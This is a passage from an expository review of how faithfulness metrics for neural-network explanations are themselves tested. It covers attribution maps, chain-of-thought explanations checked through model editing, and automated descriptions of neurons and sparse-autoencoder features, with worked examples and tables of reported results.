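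To build a pair, they picked a text and an attribution method at random. The method's explanation of the text was u, and v gave each word a random importance between 0 and 1. The six methods were LIME, Word Omission (which removes one word at a time), two versions of Gradient and two of Integrated Gradients. They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of text collection and network, using three collections and two networks, BERT (a transformer) and a smaller convolutional network. The table gives the average diagnosticity over the three collections.

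| Metric | What it measures | BERT | Convolutional network | Network runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Drop in certainty without the top words | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | Drop in certainty with only the top words | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | Correlation of importance with certainty as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Importance correlation | Correlation of importance with certainty as words are removed | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
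| Decision flip, fraction | Share of words to remove before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Decision flip, top word | Whether removing the top word changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Sufficiency leads Monotonicity by only about 0.3 percentage points, which is roughly the sampling error for 24,000 pairs. The difference in computation is clearer, since Monotonicity runs the network once per word, or 193 times for an average full-length film review.

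The 8.1% in the last row is low mainly because the formula counts ties as failures, not because the metric usually gives random explanations the better score. Removing one word rarely changes the predicted class, so both explanations usually score 0. Even if ties counted as half a success, the metric would be of little use, because its diagnosticity on BERT would be at most 0.54.

Even the best metrics scored the real explanation above the random one only about three times in four. Either the metrics are often wrong or the real explanations are sometimes no better than random, and this design cannot distinguish the two. Chan and colleagues argue that a real method is highly likely to be better because it uses the network's behaviour, but they do not measure how often it isn't (ε). If random explanations were better for a fifth of the texts, a perfect metric would score the real explanation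 higher only 80% of the time.

The pairs may also favour metrics that remove words, because LIME and Word Omission, which supply a third of the real explanations, also remove words. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) notes that comprehensiveness and sufficiency rely on texts unlike those the network was trained on. If the network behaves oddly on texts with missing words, a method and a metric that both remove words may agree for that reason. Such agreement would raise the metric's diagnosticity without showing that the metric identifies the words that matter in ordinary text.

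### Pairs built by editing the model

Random words don't make sense as a bad written explanation the way random scores do as a bad attribution map. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022), which deals with sentences that explain whether one statement follows from another, instead limits the explanation generator's input. The generator normally receives both statements and the correct label, but to produce worse explanations, the researchers gave it only one of the three. They note that an explanation written from all three may still be unfaithful, but it should be less flawed.

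Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edit one copy of a language model to identify Rihanna as a researcher and another to identify her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is therefore faithful for the first copy but unfaithful for the second.

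The researchers score both explanations against the same copy. Causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which the faithful explanation gets the strictly higher score. This is a harder test than a comparison with random scores, because both explanations are fluent, support the same answer and differ only in whether they match the model.

The experiments use two editing techniques: in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt, and MEMIT, which changes the model's weights. The main experiments use in-context editing with two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on four tasks. Fact-checking works like the Rihanna example. The analogy task removes the fact that a city is a capital but keeps the fact that it lies in the country. The counting task moves objects between categories without changing the total, for example by counting a grape as furniture and a countertop as fruit.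 The last task requires several steps of reasoning.

The table shows results for five metrics that test a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Four alter the reasoning and measure how much the model's certainty in its answer changes. The fifth, CC-SHAP, compares each input word's contribution to the answer with its contribution to the explanation. Each cell gives the score for Qwen, then Gemma.

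| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Add mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrase it | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

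No metric significantly beats 0.50 on every task with both models, and none significantly beats it on the multi-step task. Paraphrasing significantly beats 0.50 in five of its eight results, but its highest score is 0.61. Replacing the reasoning with dots scores 0.82 on fact-checking with Qwen and 0.28 with Gemma, so its results on one model are a poor guide to its results on another. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that dots and truncated sentences may themselves disturb a model, whatever the quality of the explanation.

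Two other metrics, Simulatability and Counterfactual Edits, scored between 0 and 0.08. Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer. Counterfactual Edits inserts a word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. Both give coarse scores, so most pairs tie, as with the decision flip for the top word. Using certainty instead of a yes-or-no result raised the dots metric from 0.008 to 0.824 on fact-checking with Qwen. A score near 0 is therefore not evidence that a metric does worse than guessing.

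The researchers also checked whether the edits worked, by measuring how surprising each explanation was to the edited model. The faithful explanation should be less surprising, and it was for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the new facts conflicted with well-known capitals. The analogy labels are therefore unreliable, which makes CC-SHAP's scores of 0.32 and 0.94 on that task hard to interpret. If only 40% of the labels were right, a perfect metric would score 0.40 and one that was always wrong would score 0.60.

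Even a successful edit doesn't prove that the model used the new fact to reach its answer. In-context editing puts the fact in the prompt, so a sentence repeating it will be unsurprising whether or not the model relied on the fact.

Zaman and Srivastava report that the two editing techniques give similar results, with a correlation of 0.91 between the metrics' scores on fact-checking. However, that correlation depends on the two metrics that scored about 0 under both techniques, and without them it is −0.37 for the remaining six scores. On the analogy task it stays high, at about 0.89, but the edits worked best on fact-checking. The choice of editing technique may therefore matter more than the published correlations suggest.

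### Damaging an explanation by a known amount

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) take one explanation and make it progressively worse. They use tabular data and represent an explanation as one curve per feature, each showing how the model's prediction changes with that feature's value. In a house-price model, for example, the curve for floor area might rise from −50 for a small flat to +80 for a large house.

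They add random noise to each curve at 0.5, 1 and 2 times the curve's standard deviation. In a separate version, they shuffle the curve's values, so the effect of a large house might be assigned to a small flat. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the effects but removes their connection to the feature.

They tested six metrics on 13 datasets, four kinds of model and 20 splits of the data, using curves from SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and accumulated local effects. A metric passes a comparison if it gives the intact explanation a better score than the damaged one, so guessing would pass half the time. One of the six metrics, their own, adds up the effects read off the curves and measures how well the sum reproduces the model's predictions on new data. It uses R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a sum no better than always predicting the average.

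| Metric | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.940 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Selbæk and Hammer's R² | 0.932 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-Sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.887 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Entropy | 0.341 | 0.333 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

The researchers do not claim that their metric is the best, because its average is statistically indistinguishable from that of Faithfulness Correlation.

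Faithfulness Correlation's success is surprising, since its MetaQuantus scores on ImageNet were hard to tell from random numbers. Here each comparison averages over 200 data points, which removes much of the randomness in single scores. The metric also replaces 30% of the features at a time, while the largest subset Hedström and colleagues tried covered about 0.3% of the pixels. A metric too noisy for judging one image may therefore still be useful for comparing methods over a whole dataset.

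Max-Sensitivity does about equally well at every level of damage. Noise and shuffling both make a curve jagged, so neighbouring inputs get very different explanations, and the metric detects even slight jaggedness. It would miss damage that flattened the curves, because a flat curve is perfectly stable. Faithfulness Correlation would miss damage that halved every effect, because halving leaves a correlation unchanged. A metric's result in this test therefore depends on the kind of damage researchers choose.

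### Why infidelity fails on shuffled curves

Infidelity detects noise well but gives the shuffled explanation a better score than the intact one in nearly two thirds of the comparisons. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to infidelity mainly testing the sizes of the effects, which shuffling preserves. That would explain a result near 0.5, but not the observed 0.347.

A mismatch between infidelity and the curves may account for this. Infidelity uses an explanation to predict how small changes in the input affect the output, so the ideal attribution is a rate of change. The curves instead give contributions relative to the average. Suppose a model's output is 2x and the average of x is 0. The rate of change is always 2, but the contribution is 2 at x = 1 and −2 at x = −1. Apart from a constant factor, infidelity is the squared distance from 2, which is 0 in the first case and 16 in the second,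 or 8 on average. An explanation of all zeros gets 4 in both cases, which is better on average. Infidelity can therefore favour small attributions over correct ones.

Shuffling also tends to make the attributions smaller, because a value between two recorded points on a curve is an average of its neighbours. A curve with the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 has an average squared size of 1.25 halfway between its points. After shuffling, neighbouring values often cancel out, and the average squared size over all possible orders falls to 0.75. Noise usually makes attributions larger, which fits infidelity's good results in the noise comparisons. Halving the intact curves would test this account, because infidelity should then improve even though the explanation would be worse.

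### When noise improves concentration scores

Sparseness and entropy usually give better scores to damaged explanations. Selbæk and Hammer explain that noise tends to inflate an arbitrary feature, which concentrates the attributions.

The linear model's explanation of 10, 9 and 1 has a Sparseness of 0.300. Suppose that noise raises or lowers each of the first two numbers by half and leaves the third at 1:

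| First feature | Second feature | Third feature | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13.5 | 1 | 0.316 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.455 |
| 5 | 13.5 | 1 | 0.427 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.254 |

Sparseness rises in three of the four cases, even though the explanation is worse in all of them.

The result depends on the researchers scaling the noise in proportion to each curve, which gives almost no noise to a feature with almost no effect. If the third feature also received noise of 5 in either direction, its size would become 6 or 4, and with the other two unchanged, Sparseness would fall to 0.11 or 0.17. Equal noise on every pixel of an image with a blank background would also make both scores worse. Noise therefore does not always improve Sparseness and entropy scores, but neither score reliably shows whether an explanation has become more or less accurate.

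Selbæk and Hammer also ranked the four explanation methods using intact explanations for the same model and data. The rankings by Sparseness and entropy had almost no correlation with the ranking by R² (0.012 and 0.003, respectively).

Entropy can also miss noise that is plainly visible in a heatmap. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maeß, Montavon and colleagues, 2025) reports this for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image. With little smoothing, the maps are very unstable, but they score well because their entropy is low.

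Entropy can score a noisy map better than a clean one because it first divides each attribution by the total, which hides the size of the noise. Suppose a map of 100 pixels has noise of size 10 on 98 of them and noise spikes of 1,000 on the other two. Its entropy is 2.61, which is lower, and so better, than the 3.00 of a clean map that marks 20 pixels equally. Without the spikes, the remaining noise would have an entropy of 4.58, so adding stronger noise improves the score.

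Maeß and colleagues measure noise differently. They put the maps for all classes in a matrix, one column per class, and scale each column to add up to 1. They then calculate the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it can stretch different inputs. The largest, σ₁, limits how much the explanation can amplify its input, so a small σ₁ indicates a stable explanation. The square root of the sum of the squared singular values indicates how well the maps distinguish between classes. Dividing it by σ₁ gives a combined score, the stability-sensitivity metric (SSM).

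Here are three invented examples with two pixels and two classes:

| Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 | σ₁ | SSM | Entropy of each map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 3, −2 | −2, 3 | 5 | 1.02 | 0.67 |

In the last row, large positive and negative attributions nearly cancel, which is typical of a noisy explanation. σ₁ rises to 5, but the entropy is the same as for a map with attributions of 0.6 and 0.4. SSM alone doesn't distinguish noisy maps from uniform ones, so σ₁ should be reported with it.

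For SmoothGrad on ImageNet, entropy gave its best score at a smoothing setting of 0.03, while SSM gave its best at 0.32, about ten times as much. Entropy did better with layer-wise relevance propagation, where it gave its best scores at moderate settings because heavy smoothing spread the attribution over too many pixels. Entropy can therefore detect a map that is too diffuse but miss one with a few extreme values.

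### Checking whether a metric separates methods at all

In a study of models that read scanned documents, Saifullah and colleagues test whether each metric shows any consistent difference between 13 attribution methods, without asking which explanation is better.

The test of discriminative power averages a metric's scores for each combination of dataset and model, then uses a Friedman test to check the hypothesis that all the explanation methods perform equally. If that hypothesis is rejected, Wilcoxon tests compare the methods in pairs. Thirteen methods make 78 pairs, and some would seem to differ by chance, so a Holm correction requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/78, or about 0.0006. If only wins were counted, one method would have to beat another in at least 26 of the 32 combinations of eight datasets and four models to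 reach that threshold.

For Monotonicity and Infidelity, all or nearly all the methods were statistically indistinguishable. Most were also indistinguishable on Sparseness, even though their average ranks were far apart, so a table of ranks would have shown a clear order that the data do not support.

Monotonicity failed because this version returns only 0 or 1, and any small dip in the model's certainty as features are added makes the score 0. This happened most of the time. The metric of the same name in Chan and colleagues' study returns a correlation and was among the best metrics they tested. Saifullah and colleagues also tested a correlation version, on which Occlusion and a related method did considerably better than the other methods.

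Infidelity gave nearly the same score to every method except two that use the model's attention weights, possibly because the attributions were very small. Suppose a change in the input lowers the output by 0.30, and one explanation predicts a fall of 0.001 while another predicts a rise of 0.001. Their squared errors are 0.089 and 0.091, which are nearly equal, although only the first explanation has the right direction. Infidelity can therefore detect noise in Selbæk and Hammer's test and still fail to separate real methods.

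This design assumes only that some of the methods differ in quality, because a correct metric would not separate equally good ones. A metric can also separate methods consistently for the wrong reason. For example, it would pass perfectly if it gave each method a fixed score, whatever its map looked like.

The result also depends on what counts as an independent observation. Four models trained on the same dataset share the dataset's quirks and may give similar results, so Selbæk and Hammer average over models and treat each dataset as one observation. With eight datasets, the smallest possible p-value of a two-sided Wilcoxon test is 2/2⁸, or about 0.008. No pair of methods could then pass the corrected threshold of 0.0006, and even a very good metric would seem unable to tell any two methods apart. Such a study would need more datasets or fewer comparisons.

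### Whether beating random is too easy

Chan and colleagues' proof covers pairs with the wrong label, but not pairs that are too easy to tell apart. Suppose a metric's score for a single text varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 1. If real explanations score 3 points better than random ones on average, the real one scores better 98% of the time. If two decent methods differ by 0.2 points on average, the better one scores better only 56% of the time. The metric would have nearly perfect diagnosticity against random explanations, but it would be little better than chance at comparing two decent methods, which is what people usually need to do.

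Averaging over texts helps if the metric is noisy but unbiased. With 100 texts, the same metric would pick the better of the two decent methods 92% of the time. Averaging does not help if the metric consistently favours the wrong kind of explanation, as Sparseness did with noise.

A comparison with random explanations is therefore a useful minimum test. If the real explanations being compared are better than the random ones, a metric that fails for reasons other than ties probably can't separate explanations that are closer in quality either. Passing gives little information about how small a difference the metric can detect.

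Graded damage is better suited to that question, because researchers can match the damage to the differences between real methods. In Selbæk and Hammer's study, the R² of partial dependence was 0.702 and fell to 0 when the noise was between 1 and 2 standard deviations. The loss from random noise grows with the square of its size, so noise of 0.5 standard deviations should lower R² by about 0.04 to 0.18, a range that includes the gap of 0.096 between SHAP and partial dependence. Faithfulness Correlation passed 94% of the comparisons at that noise level, so it can probably detect a gap of this size. The gap between partial dependence and accumulated local effects was only 0.011. Testing whether any of the metrics could detect that would require much weaker noise, between about 0.1 and 0.25 standard deviations.

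## The same tests for descriptions of neurons and concepts

An attribution map explains one decision. Some researchers instead describe what makes each part of a network respond, using a short description such as "dogs" or "algebraic equations". The part may be a neuron, whose output for a given input is a number called its activation, or a learned feature, which is a pattern spread over many neurons. Researchers often find such features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the first one's activations by combining a few patterns from a long list.

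Language models can write and score these descriptions, a method called automated interpretability. One model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common. A second model uses the description to predict which texts activate the feature, and the score measures how well its predictions match the real activations.

The true importance of a pixel is unknown, but running the network shows how strongly a neuron responds to each input. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use these responses to write almost all the existing metrics for neuron descriptions in one form, s(a, c). The list a contains the neuron's activations on a set of inputs, and c records whether the description fits each input, according to human raters, existing labels or a model. The metrics differ in how they compare the two lists.

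Both MetaQuantus questions also apply to descriptions of neurons and concepts. A good score should stay about the same when incidental choices change, and it should fall when someone makes the description wrong.

### Removing and adding labels

A common way to check a description is to show people the images that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall, the share of activating inputs that the description covers. It doesn't measure precision, the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron.

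Their example is a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It activates only on the dogs and the cat. The description "animal" fits all three of those pictures, so its recall is 3/3, the same as for the correct description "pet". The raters never see the bear, the monkey or the flamingo, which are animals that don't activate the neuron. Precision is 3/6 for "animal", which shows that the description is too broad, but it is 2/2 for "dog", which is too narrow because it leaves out the cat.

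The researchers turned this into two tests. The missing labels test removes each of a correct description's labels with a probability of one half, which imitates a description that is too specific. The extra labels test adds labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates one that is too general. Suppose a neuron activates on 10 of 1,000 photographs and the correct description fits exactly those 10:

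| Labels | Photos labelled | Recall | Precision | IoU | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Half removed | 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.995 | 0.71 |
| Doubled | 20 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.990 | 0.70 |

IoU (intersection over union) is the number of photographs that both activate the neuron and carry the label, divided by the number that do at least one. The ten added labels do not change recall because it is calculated only from the photographs that activate the neuron, and the added labels are all on other photographs.

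Accuracy, the share of photographs on which label and neuron agree, barely changes in either test because 980 photographs have neither a label nor an activation. The change is even smaller for neurons that activate less often. If a neuron activates on one input in 1,000, removing half the labels lowers accuracy by only 0.0005. Oikarinen and colleagues identify this imbalance between active and inactive inputs as the main reason that metrics fail. It matters especially for sparse autoencoders, whose features activate rarely by design.

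### Which metrics pass

The researchers ran both tests on neurons and other units from image and language models in eight settings, and on simulated neurons that matched their descriptions exactly. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons in every test. The table gives the results for the real networks.

| Metric | Score fell after removing labels | Score fell after adding labels | Verdict |
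|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails |
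| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |

Of the 18 metrics, only the five in the upper half passed. F1-score combines precision and recall, and always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. AUC is the probability that a random activating input has a higher label than a random non-activating one. Mean activation difference compares a neuron's average activation on labelled and unlabelled inputs.

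Removing labels at random leaves precision about the same on average, so small chance changes probably lowered it for about half the neurons and raised it for the rest. Its 45.7% is therefore not evidence that precision is sensitive to missing labels. As with the reactivity IEC, we should compare such results with 50% rather than 0.

The choice of inputs can make a good metric fail. To save money, researchers often score a description on a mixture of the most strongly activating inputs and a few random ones. With 25 of each, adding false labels lowered the correlation for only 60.3% of the neurons. If a neuron activates on 1% of inputs, doubling the labels puts a false label on about 1% of all inputs, and 25 random inputs have a 78% chance of including none of these. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), scores were significantly lower on random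 text fragments alone than on the mixture, though the learned features still beat the baselines.

Insensitivity to missing labels can also be useful. Some researchers ask an image generator for pictures that match the description, then treat every other picture as a non-match, though some of those may match too. Because their labels are incomplete, they choose metrics that missing labels don't affect. Oikarinen and colleagues accept this reasoning but advise against relying on such a metric alone. One remedy is to measure precision on generated inputs and recall with human raters, then combine the two into an F1-score.

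They also compared the metrics on neurons whose function is known. In the last layer of a classifier, each neuron stands for one class, so the class name is the correct description. A good metric should score correct pairs of neuron and description higher than incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.877, cosine similarity 0.867, the area under the precision-recall curve 0.841, and IoU and F1-score both 0.814. Precision scored 0.804 despite failing the label test, so the tests predict this ranking only roughly. They caution that neurons in earlier layers may behave differently.

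Cosine similarity can also change when a constant is added to every activation, a weakness the label tests miss. If a neuron's activations on four inputs are 1, 0, 0 and 0 and the labels are the same, the cosine is 1. Adding 1 to every activation lowers it to 0.76, although the description fits just as well. Correlation stays at 1 because it subtracts the average first.

### How much the scores depend on incidental choices

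Removing labels tests whether a score reacts, whereas *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it stays stable. The study varied four choices that researchers make when they score descriptions automatically. It used about 250 features at a time from sparse autoencoders trained on two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. Hedström, the lead author of the MetaQuantus paper, is a co-author.

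- **Corpus:** the texts came from the Pile (a mixed collection on which the autoencoders were trained), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
- **Draw:** for each feature, they drew 10 examples at random from the 100 that activated it most, five times.
- **Explainer:** either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the description.
- **Paraphrase:** they scored the original description and three rewordings of it.

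The study scored the descriptions with four metrics, using Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout. Simulation measures the correlation between the feature's real activations and those the scorer predicts from the description. Detection measures whether the scorer can tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. Fuzzing measures whether the scorer can tell if the words marked in a text are the ones the feature responds to. Purity measures how exclusively the feature's strongest activations fall on texts that express the described concept.

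They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features measures how much one feature's score changes between conditions. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 across features and 0.05 across repeated scores of one feature, the ICC is 0.04/0.0425, or 0.94. If the standard deviation across features is only 0.05, the same noise gives an ICC of 0.5. The researchers treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or more as good. Each cell gives the value for Pythia, then Apertus.

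| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly depend on how a description is worded, but every metric's scores depend heavily on which texts the researchers happen to use. Fuzzing does poorly in every row. Its average score was only 0.51 to 0.57, and guessing gives 0.5, so there was little real difference between features for it to measure.

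For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. Since the descriptions barely changed, Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the instability in the simulation score comes from the texts used for scoring. Comparing the descriptions would therefore not reveal it.

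The average simulation scores suggest that some of this variation is systematic:

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |

If the draws were independent, the scores of two unrelated models should not rise and fall together like this. A fixed random seed that picked the same positions from every feature's list of top examples could explain it. A shift that affects all the features counts as variation within each feature, so it lowers this ICC even if the ranking of features stays the same. From the published averages and spreads, we estimate that removing the shift would raise Pythia's simulation ICC from −0.02 to about 0.12, which is still poor. Researchers would have to average about 22 such draws per feature to reach 0.75.

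On average, fewer than one of the ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw was also in the top ten in another, which is about what random selection would give. On Pythia, about nine of the ten features with the highest detection scores stayed in the top ten when their descriptions were reworded.

A low ICC across corpora is harder to interpret, because a feature that responds to legal language may really be easier to describe on one corpus than another. However, the features with the highest simulation scores overlapped no more than expected by chance between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text.

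The four choices together explained more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did in all eight combinations of metric and model. The type accounted for at most 3% in seven of them and 15% in the other. These shares are approximate. The draw's share for simulation on Pythia, for example, is 59% in the paper's text but 50% in its appendix. Nobody knows how much the three types differ in quality, so a small share doesn't prove that the metrics missed a difference. But it means that someone who compares two autoencoders from different papers may mostly be comparing the texts used to score them.

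An earlier study, *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, found similar trouble with repeatability. It required a correlation of at least 0.9 between two runs for a measure to be acceptable, and dropped four measures after its reliability checks. One of them, LLM-Score, has a language model guess activations from a description, much like simulation. Two others are based on how often the words that activate a concept occur together, and the fourth is based on how the model's training loss responds to a tiny push towards the concept.

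### A steady metric that may not react

Detection was the steadiest metric overall, but it probably reacts weakly to descriptions that are too general. It compares ten strongly activating texts with ten random texts that don't activate the feature, and reports the AUC. Oikarinen and colleagues found that AUC often fails to detect added labels, as does correlation when half the inputs are strongly activating. They didn't test detection's exact combination of AUC and evenly split texts, but the calculation is similar. If an overly general description fits 5% of ordinary texts, a random sample of ten will include no such text about 60% of the time, and the score will stay the same.

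### Descriptions of networks that have learned nothing

These scores can be compared with scores from a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions with randomised weights. In many settings, the descriptions of features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

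MetaQuantus would count this as a failure to react, but the scores may be correct. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so one of its features can respond mainly to a particular word. A description that names the word then predicts the feature's activations well. The linear model raised the same problem, since an exact explanation of a broken model deserved a perfect score. High scores on random networks show that a feature can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend routinely reporting a random network's scores, along with measures of how abstract the features are.

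*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, includes a similar comparison. The trained network's features scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability than the random network's. The two networks differed more on another test, in which classifiers that read a network's internal activations directly were right 94% of the time with the trained network and 84% with the random one. The 84% accuracy also shows that a network that has learned nothing still keeps a lot of information about the text.

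Researchers can also randomise the autoencoder and leave the network alone. This comparison is closer to a random explainer, because it tests what training the autoencoder adds. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability and fully trained ones scored 0.90, so full training added little to this score.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) scores how well a description captures the way intervening on a feature changes the model's output. As a reference, the researchers shuffled the descriptions among the features, so that each feature got a fluent description of another one. Features from a random autoencoder had no interpretable effects on the output, even in late layers, so this kind of score may separate random features from learned ones where scores based on predicting activations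 do not.

### Which parts of MetaQuantus carry over

The noise test applies most directly to descriptions of neurons and concepts. Researchers can change one incidental choice, hold everything else fixed, and check whether the scores and rankings shift. The ICC accounts for the size of a change, unlike a Wilcoxon p-value.

The definition of a minor perturbation does not apply here, because it requires the predicted class to stay the same and a neuron's activation has no predicted class. Researchers instead have to judge which choices are incidental, and this is easy for a rewording but debatable for the choice of corpus. A closer equivalent would be to add slight noise to the network's weights and count it as minor if the neuron's activations hardly changed.

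The reactivity test changes the most. Hedström and colleagues damage the network or the input and have to assume that the explanations get worse. Removing labels is known to make the description worse and doesn't change the network, so a good metric's score should fall. Researchers can also vary the amount of damage, as Selbæk and Hammer did with attribution curves. Removing a tenth of the labels lowers a correct description's IoU from 1 to 0.9, and removing half lowers it to 0.5.

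The starting description doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a neuron activates on 10 inputs and a flawed description covers 20, including 6 of those 10. Its IoU is 6/24, or 0.25. If randomly removing half of the description's labels leaves 3 right and 7 wrong, the IoU falls to 3/17, or 0.18. Removing labels selectively would be riskier because it can improve the description. For example, if a neuron responds only to dogs and its description is "pets", removing the cats makes the description better.

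Averaging the tests, as MC does, would be a mistake here too. Recall's results of 98.7% and 0% average out to 49%, much like the 0.5 that MC gives a metric that never changes. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid this by requiring a metric to pass every test.

Some uncertainty remains because the people or models that provide the labels make mistakes. The label tests also cover only what activates a neuron. A neuron could respond to every dog and nothing else without affecting the network's answers, and the description "dogs" would still get a perfect IoU. Testing whether a description captures the neuron's role would require changing the neuron's activation and checking the effect on the output, as the intervention scores do.
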